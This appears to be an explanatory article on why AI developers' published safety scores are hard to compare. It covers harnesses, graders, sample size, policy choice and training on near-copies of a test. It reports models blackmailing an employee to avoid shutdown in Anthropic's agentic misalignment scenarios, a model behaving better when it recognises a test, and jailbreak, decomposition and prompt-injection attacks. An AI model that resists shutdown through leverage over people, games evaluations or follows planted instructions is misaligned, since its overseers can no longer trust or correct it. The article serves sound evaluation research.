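# Comparing AI developers' safety scores when their spending on evaluation differs

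## What a safety score measures and how spending changes it

A safety score is an AI model's numerical result on a test for harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, publish these scores when they release a model. Customers, journalists and regulators then compare the scores, which is difficult because the companies spend different amounts of money on different things before they publish.

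Suppose Lab A publishes a score of 98% safe responses on a public test of harmful requests, and Lab B publishes 92% on the same test. Lab B's model failed four times as often, on 8% of prompts against 2%. Lab A's model may be safer, but the difference could have other causes. Lab A may have trained its model on questions very like the ones in the test, or run the test with protective instructions that Lab B left out. Lab B may have asked every question ten times and counted the worst answer. If the test is short, a few points may be luck.

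### The main kinds of score

The 98% and 92% are refusal scores. Testers calculate a refusal score by sending a model requests it should decline and counting how often it declines them or redirects them to something safe. Developers usually publish the result in a system card, the report they release with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% across sixteen policy areas and seven languages.

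A model could reach 100% on such a test by refusing everything, so developers also measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a public test called XSTest asks how to "kill" a docker process, which just means stopping a piece of software. A model that refuses because of the word "kill" fails that question. Anthropic found no over-refusals for Fable 5.1 on its own set of harmless requests under the conditions that produced the 94.67%.

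Tests of resistance to attack add an adversary, who disguises the request or hides instructions in a web page that the model will read. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. This rate depends heavily on the number of tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from Gray Swan, a company whose business is attacking AI systems, for 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

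Models now also act as agents that send email, browse and buy things for a user, and testers count how often they misbehave in simulated work. OpenAI tested its models in mock messaging, sales and project-management software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish the job. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%.

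Unlike all of these, tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model *can* do, such as help make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether or not it would normally agree to, so a high score is worse than a low one. Anthropic judged from such tests that Fable 5.1's underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

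Most of the published scores come from the developers. Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations in-house, and its card is more than 200 pages long. Specialist firms, government institutes and university groups run other tests, sometimes at a developer's invitation, and publish some of the results in papers or on leaderboards.

### What the money buys

A company can spend on safety work that changes how its model behaves in general. OpenAI, for example, describes teaching Astra from a large and varied set of examples of how its principles apply in real situations. If such training succeeds, users encounter fewer failures and the model scores higher on almost any sensible test.

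Test-specific tuning is training or adjustment that raises the score on one test more than it improves behaviour elsewhere. It can be far cheaper than improving behaviour generally, since a public safety test may contain only a few hundred prompts. It can also happen without bad intent, because a developer that gathers training text from the internet may collect the test by accident.

From outside, the results of these two kinds of spending look alike. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes new training techniques and reports that refusals rose from 59% to 91.5% when the company tried to trick its models into giving disallowed help with cyberattacks. Either kind of spending would produce such a rise. The system card gives better evidence for a related set of attacks. Half of the prompts there came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training, and the company built several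 of its agent tests only after Astra's training had ended. Both steps make tuning a less likely explanation for the gains. Still, as OpenAI points out, the attackers had written their prompts to break earlier models, so the older models were at a disadvantage.

Testing effort is the time, money and skill that testers put into looking for failures or drawing out abilities. More effort usually lowers a behaviour score, because a harder search finds more failures. Suppose a model gives way to one attack in a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the same model gives way at least once in 15 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. Real attempts are not independent, a problem with this kind of calculation that Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn about in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. How quickly the chance rises with more tries therefore depends on who is attacking and how.

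The size of the effect varies from model to model, so it can change how models rank. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) tested nine models on a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, first in plain form and then with text added by an automated attack method to get past the models' defences. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about a tenth of its score and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than half. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, while the small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from sixth to third. If one developer had published its result on the plain requests and another its result under attack, a reader would have learned very little about which model was safer.

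Labs also put effort into grading. Anthropic deliberately grades its refusal test conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure. Many of the answers it counted against Fable 5.1 actively discouraged drug use but then gave some procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them and published a higher score, so a lab that pays for a stricter test gets a worse score.

Testers' skill can affect the result of a safety evaluation more than the number of prompts they send. When outside testers probed Fable 5.1's defences against cyber misuse, one firm sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. In a separate exercise, testers split their goal into innocent-looking pieces and used a second, weaker model to help assemble them. They got working attack code in four sessions out of ten. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed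 and the weaker model supplied the critical steps. Still, the first result alone would have made the defences look stronger.

In tests of dangerous abilities, low effort makes a model look safer in another way. These tests depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it good tools and enough time. A lab that puts little effort into elicitation will record a low ability, which makes the model seem safer. Across all these tests, the lab that puts in the least effort tends to get the best safety score.

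### The score as a sum

It helps to write a behaviour score as four parts:

**score = behaviour in use + gain from test-specific tuning + effect of test conditions + noise**

Behaviour in use is the share of safe responses that the model would give to comparable requests from real users. Most readers think the score measures this, and general safety work raises it. The tuning gain is any improvement the lab has made on this test beyond the improvement in behaviour in use. Test conditions include the harness (the software, prompts, tools and settings used to test the model) and the grader, which is often a judge model (a language model that marks another model's answers). They also include testing effort, which usually lowers the score. Noise is the random variation in which prompts and answers were sampled.

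Subtract Lab B's sum from Lab A's and the six points become a sum of four differences. The published scores fix only the total. Here are three ways to reach it, in percentage points:

| If in real use... | Behaviour in use | Test-specific tuning | Test conditions | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A is safer | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The labs are equally safe | 0 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 6 |
| Lab B is safer | −3 | +4 | +4 | +1 | 6 |

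The scores of 98% and 92% give no reason to prefer one row over another, because there are eight unknown quantities, four per lab, and only two published numbers. Telling the rows apart takes more measurements, such as a second score on unseen prompts, meaning questions the developer could not have trained on or tuned against.

Values like those in the third row are quite ordinary, at least for test conditions. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, and 99.53% with them. That difference of almost five points is most of the gap between Lab A and Lab B. The instructions also move Fable 5.1 from below the older Claude Opus 5 to above it, because Opus 5 rises only from 96.34% to 98.54%. Written instructions also changed the results of OpenAI's simulated office work. When the company gave its models a policy on when to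 ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%, which shrank the gap between the two models from 15.4 points to 5.

Noise depends mostly on the length of the test. One HELM Safety test has just 100 prompts. If two labs score 98% and 92% on a test of that size, and we treat their runs as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is √(0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.92 × 0.08/100), or about 3 points. The 95% range for the true gap is then roughly zero to 12 points. With 1,000 prompts it would be about 4 to 8, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap. Published margins can be wider than in both of these examples. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of appropriate responses was 60% for Fable 5.1's underlying model and 54% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, each give or take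 14 points. Anthropic called the two models, which were also six points apart, comparable.

The sum is a bookkeeping device rather than a law, because its parts can interact. For example, tuning to a test may raise a score under one set of instructions and not under another. Ulurmak and Kurban list more contributors to the gap between a score and what it stands for, including the pressure to optimise, the amount of test evidence and the shift from training to real use. They decline to treat these as independent or to add them up. But they agree on the point that matters for Lab A and Lab B, which is that nobody observes the target directly, so test scores alone cannot show how far a score has drifted from it.

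### What readers have to compare

Unlike the invented labs, real developers often haven't used the same test. When Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety, a previous survey had counted 102 safety tests published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues called the set used by developers that reported safety results "narrow and idiosyncratic". They ran five tests on 24 models themselves, under one procedure. Developers therefore couldn't choose the tests or the harness, but they could still tune their models to the tests, since all five were public. Kaiyom and colleagues also cautioned that their methods might not have drawn out all of the top model's risky behaviour.

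Reporting is still patchy two years later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked seven prominent models against a list of public tests of safety and responsible behaviour, and found no reported results for most combinations of model and test. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the tests. HELM Safety has also become much less able to distinguish between models. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, a range that would include both Lab A and Lab B.

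Some published scores don't show what kind of failure occurred. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the developers of the open model OLMo 2 reported safety as a single average over six datasets, so readers couldn't tell a weakness on toxicity from one on bias. Scores also become outdated between releases. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare figures from its older system cards with newer ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

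*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Those in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to make safety decisions about their own products. They used internal attack exercises, user logs and user feedback, which outsiders rarely see. Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, cannot represent the industry. But if this practice is common, a lab can spend heavily on finding and fixing failures in private, and its public score will improve only to the extent that those fixes affect behavior the public test measures.

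The interviewees had hoped that their benchmarks would let people compare companies and hold them to account, but several did not know whether anyone was using the benchmarks. One, who had worked in evaluation for more than ten years, thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as public relations and saw no clear consequence for a bad score. This interviewee also told Li and colleagues that a prompt stays valid only until its author shares it, because it will soon end up in developers' training data. The interviewee therefore gave each published dataset an estimated expiry date and regularly updated the benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

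## Checking that two scores come from the same test

The first check on a gap between two scores is also the cheapest. Before asking whether Lab A's 98% comes from safer behaviour or from tuning, find out whether Lab A and Lab B ran the same test. Two system cards can name the same benchmark and describe quite different measurements, so put the cards side by side and go through six questions:

1. Did both labs use the same version of the prompts, in the same format? Multiple-choice and free-text versions of a question count as different tests.
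2. Did they use the same harness, including any tools and any software that splits a task into steps?
3. Did the same judge model grade the answers, with the same instructions?
4. Did they test the same kind of system? One lab may have tested the bare model and the other the finished product, with its standing instructions and filters.
5. Did they use the same sampling settings? These include the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), the limit on answer length and the amount of reasoning the model may do.
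6. Were there enough prompts to tell the two scores apart?

The comparison can still be useful if an answer is "no". Readers can look up how much that difference has changed scores elsewhere and compare that amount with the gap between the two scores. If a card doesn't give the answer, that counts as a possible "no".

### How far the harness can move a score

The most detailed evidence on harnesses in safety tests comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study by a single researcher with a medical background. Gringras gave six leading models of early 2026 the same 2,617 questions in four different ways, and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses after removing faulty records. The questions came from four public benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). Gringras preregistered the main experiment by publicly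 filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

In the plain condition, the model got a question and answered it. The other three conditions used a scaffold, the part of a harness that organises how a model works through a task. With a scaffold called ReAct, the model reasoned in steps and could use a few simple tools. In the multi-agent condition, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's draft, and the first copy could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model broke the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately and combined the results.

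ReAct and the critic hardly mattered on average. The share of safe answers was 75.9% for plain questions, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Map-reduce brought it down to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. The fall was very uneven. These are the five models with results on all four benchmarks:

| Model | Plain question | Map-reduce | Change in points |
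|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | +0.9 |

Llama 4 moves from last place to second, though its score barely changes. Opus leads it by 18 points in one column and by less than 2 in the other.

On the sycophancy questions, the rate at which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. The average effect over all the models was +0.4 points. So a reader can't correct a score by subtracting a typical harness effect, because the correction may have the wrong sign for that model.

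Much of the drop in scores under map-reduce came from a change in the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split them up, the answer options almost never reached the copies working on the parts. When Gringras put the options back for a set of 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. A company that ran its product this way would still see the lower scores on these benchmarks, but they are weak evidence that the model had become less safe.

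The format of a question matters even without a scaffold. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of free-text answers to the same questions. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 ahead of Opus on multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but behind it on free text (60.0% to 75.0%). Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key and a judge model graded the free text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the grader. A reader comparing two system cards has the same problem, often without knowing it. Gringras wrote in an earlier post on the experiment, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that none of the major model cards reviewed for the project gave the format.

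That post also shows that even a careful tester can publish a score for the wrong model. It ranked Gemini 3 Pro last on sycophancy, with just 6.0% of plain answers resisting the user. The revised paper drops the result because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced the 2,000 responses filed under Gemini 3 Pro's name.

The experiment has weaknesses. Gringras built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. Gringras also wrote simple scaffolds for the experiment, and commercial ones may behave differently. Still, large harness effects appear in other fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching the harness on a popular coding test changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

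### What government testers learned by testing together

In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same benchmark on the same model, which rival labs rarely do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for Llama 3.1 405B on a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples first, and two of them used the same eight.

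The teams then swapped code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The original spread of 6.5 points, all from one model, is about the size of the gap between Lab A and Lab B. Readers of system cards don't have the weekly meetings or the access to each other's code that the technical staff needed to find the cause.

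On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the same teams' scores differed by more than 9 points, though no bug was involved. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts. It scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 73.3 for the British team.

In a later exercise on agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of two judge models with those of human graders in nine languages, on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. The judges disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user for a detail, human graders failed it and some judges passed it. With disagreement this large, changing the judge could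 easily produce a six-point gap.

The same project included hacking exercises, which measure a dangerous ability. The instructions for one task referred to a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faulty test environments in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults make a model look safer, as weak elicitation does.

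Some seemingly important differences in setup had little effect on the results. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text it could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) let it solve almost no extra tasks. Raising the temperature worsened one of the two models' performance and made little difference to the other's.

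The temperature result complicates the fifth question on the list, because a setting that is identical for both models may still suit one better. Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials to find good settings for each model before the full test. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning to the test. It suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the best available product to find out the most a model can do. This division seems sensible, and the standard harness is the better choice for comparing two labs' refusal scores.

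Even with identical settings, two testers may get different results from the same model if they use different hosting companies. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, and one ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. A broken reply counts as wrong on a science test, but a careless grader might count it as safe on a refusal test.

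The network has published three joint exercises, none of which compared leading labs' current models on safety. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a survey from November, found no later exercise. The network finished its first guidance on good practice in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Scores before and after safeguards

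The fourth question on the list, about the kind of system, matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. A lab can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training to refuse and filters on the output. The early test shows how much harm someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed, for example because an attacker bypassed them or stole the model. The later test shows whether the safeguards work.

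Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that labs should publish scores both with and without safeguards, and illustrate why with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

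| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think o1 and GPT-4o were equally dangerous, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. The second column alone makes o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 would be more useful to a poisoner if someone broke through the safeguards on both. A model can also have a low compliance rate because it knows too little to help, in which case the rate is no evidence that the lab's safeguards would hold on a more capable successor.

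When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the labs' reports, OpenAI had published results from before and after safeguards for o1. Anthropic had reported abilities for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and Google had reported only results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Those Claude and Gemini figures weren't comparable, because the Claude figures measured what a model could do with most of its refusals removed, while the Gemini figures measured what a model would do with safeguards in place.

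Ordinary refusal scores have a milder version of this problem. The standing instructions on claude.ai, which raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by almost five points, are a kind of safeguard. The score with them is the better guide for people who use the website, while businesses that build on the bare model are better served by the score without them.

### Whether there were enough prompts

Even if everything else matches, the gap between two scores may be too small to distinguish from chance with the number of prompts used. Gringras calculated that with 500 questions per condition and a starting score of 90%, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 points, and would often miss smaller drops. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on a 198-question science test, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

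Much larger gaps can fail a significance test too. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, scored 20 models on their compliance with ten safety policies, using about 23 prompts per policy. The best model, Claude Haiku 3.5, averaged 86.2% and the worst, Cohere's Command R, 52.4%. An overall test found a significant difference among the models (p = 0.04). But after correcting for 190 pairwise comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models, including the best and worst, which were 34 points apart.

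Contreras gave each model ten scores, one per policy, and the scores varied widely between policies. The average across models was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. With that much variation and only ten scores per model, two models' averages would have to differ by roughly 40 points to pass the corrected test, going by the published figures.

Contreras attributes the result to the small sample and expects a larger one to separate the models. The choice of statistical test also matters. Most of the scatter arises because some policies are hard for every model. All the models faced the same ten policies, so comparing them policy by policy would remove that shared difficulty. An estimate from the published averages and spreads suggests this would cut the gap needed to tell two models apart to about 20 points, and the best and worst models would then differ clearly.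 Two labs' scores on the same prompts are therefore much more informative if the labs publish results for each prompt, or at least for each category.

The margin of error also depends on how broad the claim is. If the claim is only about these ten policies, the sample is the 226 usable prompts each model answered, and the margin of error on the 34-point gap is about 8 points. If the claim is that one model is safer in general, the sample is the ten policies, which is small. Adding 1,000 more prompts about misinformation would shrink the first margin but have almost no effect on the second.

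### Whose rules the test enforces

Every safety test needs a rule about what counts as a failure. The policies in Contreras's test came from the American startup that makes the testing software. They count any impersonation of a real person without consent as a violation, though Contreras acknowledges that developers may see some of it as satire. That may be part of the reason for the poor result of 24.3%. The grading model could not apply the copyright policy consistently to a request for the exact text of *War and Peace*, a novel from the 1860s, so Contreras removed the prompt.

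The problem is worse when one of the competitors wrote the rules. In one comparison, researchers split OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, into rules. An AI auditor tried to get each model to break them in conversations of up to 30 turns. GPT-5.2 broke the rules in 3.6% of conversations, GPT-5 in 5.1%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 6.1% and the much older GPT-4o in 11.7%.

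These scores don't show that GPT-5.2 is safer than Gemini. With about 200 conversations per model, the difference is 7 violations against 12, which could easily be chance. It also depends on how much reasoning GPT-5.2 does. Its rate was 3.6% with a medium amount but 7.1% with a low amount, which is worse than Gemini's. And OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, while Google has no reason to. When the researchers tested the models against Anthropic's rules for Claude instead, the order reversed, with a violation rate of 15.0% for GPT-5.2 and 12.4% for Gemini, though this difference could also be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had trained on those rules, had a rate of about 2% against them and 5.6% against OpenAI's, which is close to Gemini's rate against OpenAI's rules.

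A lower violation rate may mean that a model is safer or only that it is closer to one company's rules, depending on the violations. GPT-4o had five violations involving users under 18, including romantic role-play with a 15-year-old. GPT-5 had none, which almost anyone would call safer. But Claude Opus 4.5 broke Anthropic's rules by refusing to say "I love you" to a user of a companion app whose operator had explicitly allowed affection. A company with stricter views on companion apps might have scored the same reply as a success.

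Readers need the individual violations, not just a single percentage, to compare labs only on violations that every lab's rules forbid. The percentages are more useful for comparing one company's models over time. The fall from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 is good evidence that OpenAI has got better at making its models do what it wants, although the auditor missed some failures that a different method found.

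### When agent benchmarks disagree

Labs sometimes report different benchmarks altogether. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) collected results for twelve models on four benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks rank models in a similar order. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet targets in ways that break ethical or legal rules.

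The rankings showed no detectable agreement, with a score of 0.10 (p = 0.94) on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orders). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded.

There is some reason to doubt the AgentDojo figures, however. They show a 100% success rate for attacks on three of the most capable models, yet the same three resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the weakness is real. They argue that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and they note that the order of the models was similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, all the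 attack rates would be reversed, and the order would still be just as similar across workplaces. With the rates corrected for such an error, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe of the eleven models with complete results on all four benchmarks, and the rankings would agree moderately well.

Some of the contradictions don't depend on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick fell for 42% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where no other model exceeded 2%, but it had the second-lowest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench, at 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unsafe score of 6% on AgentHarm but the second-highest rate of misconduct on ODCV-Bench, at 45%. These results don't necessarily mean that anything went wrong, because refusing to help a criminal, ignoring a planted instruction and staying honest under pressure are different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Resistance to planted instructions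 matters most for an agent that will read incoming email, while ODCV-Bench is the first result to check for an agent that will be given sales targets.

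## What happens when a lab trains on the test

Even when two labs run the same test, one may have trained its model on very similar material, and outsiders usually can't tell. Anthropic, however, has published an experiment in which it did this on purpose, and has said which of its released models had such training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on near-copies of a safety test and on quite different material, then used a separate assessment to see which improvement carried over.

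### The test and the held-out audit

The test developed from Anthropic's 2025 report *Agentic misalignment*, the company's term for an AI agent turning against the organisation it works for. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to a shorter companion post to Anthropic's 2026 study, *Teaching Claude why*.

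These rates don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal. They knew of no real cases when they published. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. The score in most of the experiments below is the average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of scenario, so lower is better.

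For a held-out audit (a separate assessment that did not guide the training), Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. One AI model improvises a situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another grades the result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the version in use in autumn 2025, which started from about 400 short scenario outlines. In one, a user of a coding tool asks chemistry questions until it becomes clear that they are making drugs. In another, the auditor tries to persuade the model, through a Socratic dialogue about ethics, to copy itself to an outside server. The audit therefore tests for some of the same behaviours as the blackmail test, such as self-preservation and sabotage, and for many others.

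### Near-copies of the test against advice for users

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models Anthropic built them from. Both had finished pretraining before the 2025 report came out, so their pretraining data could not have included its descriptions of the scenarios.

To make the near-copies, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. Each gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers ran a model on these scenarios and used a judge model to keep only the transcripts in which it behaved well. They then trained Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 of these transcripts. Every one showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

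The researchers reduced misconduct much more by improving the answers. They gave the model extra instructions while it generated its transcripts, for example to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training on the results. The AI had already resisted every temptation in the earlier transcripts, but in the new ones it also tended to reason openly about its ethical obligations. Training on the new transcripts cut misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

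The different material consisted of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it has no opportunity to do anything drastic.

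| Added training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct on the held-out audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those they compared. The last two rows alone would make those models look equally safe. The gain from the near-copies was therefore mostly or entirely specific to the test, while at least part of the gain from the advice extended to other situations. Training on the advice also took about a twenty-eighth as much text.

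Training material doesn't always work better the less it resembles the test. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, higher than with the plainest near-copies of the test. The answers in the two datasets also came from different procedures, so the advice may have done better on the audit partly because its answers were better.

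Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail.

In a smaller test of the same idea, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small open model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of those answers. The figure rose to 94.5% when each example began with a sentence stating the policy of always boxing the final answer. But it also rose to 62.5% when the sentence was an irrelevant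 one about the question being part of a larger set, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for that. Boxing answers is very different from resisting blackmail, but the result is a reason to be cautious about explaining why one kind of training carries over and another doesn't. A reader can compare two labs without that explanation, as long as there is some measurement of how far the gain extends.

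The main result comes from a single lab, which trained its own older and smaller models and checked them with its own audit. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers' models may respond differently and that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to larger models. Anthropic's audits also rely heavily on Claude models as auditors and judges, and these might miss faults they share with the model under test.

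### What an outsider would have concluded about Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had also used the near-copies to train models that it sold. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models trained on them. According to the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from the agentic misalignment tests, and the model took a deceptive action twice. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the near-copies, later scored 0%.

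An outsider comparing those two scores would have wrongly concluded that the models were equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. All the checks on test conditions would have supported the outsider's conclusion, because the same company had run the same family of tests, and 52,000 prompts left hardly any noise.

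A comparison with another company could have been misleading in the same way. Suppose Lab B had never trained on anything like the blackmail test, and its model misbehaved in 10% of runs. Sonnet 4.5 would have looked much better. It may well have been better, but the gap would have been poor evidence of that, because training on near-copies of the test had cut Sonnet 4's misbehavior rate from 22% to about 1% without improving its results on the audit.

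The score would also have exaggerated how much Anthropic had improved on its previous model. Sonnet 4.5 did improve on Sonnet 4, doing more than 50% better on the automated audit's main measure of misaligned behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 card also reports preliminary findings from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an early version acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. (Those tests drew partly on the agentic misalignment scenario, so they weren't fully independent of it.) A misconduct rate of 2 in 52,000 suggests that Anthropic had practically eliminated the problem, but these broader tests suggest that it had roughly halved it.

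A very careful reader might have been suspicious at the time. Anthropic reported in the card that Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. The company expected this to be related to an expansion of its safety training, which now covered behaviours "broadly similar to some of those tested here". This appears in the section on recognising tests but not in the discussion of the blackmail results about ten pages later. Alexa Pan used the card to argue on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that recognising tests seemed to make the model appear better behaved in them. Anthropic didn't make its plain statement about the near-copies until May 2026, months after customers had started using the model.

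That statement is easier to believe than most company claims about their own safety scores, because it makes the company's product look worse. The same reason doesn't apply to the accompanying claim that later models are better.

### Perfect scores without any tuning

By May 2026, the test could no longer distinguish between Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score, whether or not it had trained on the near-copies.

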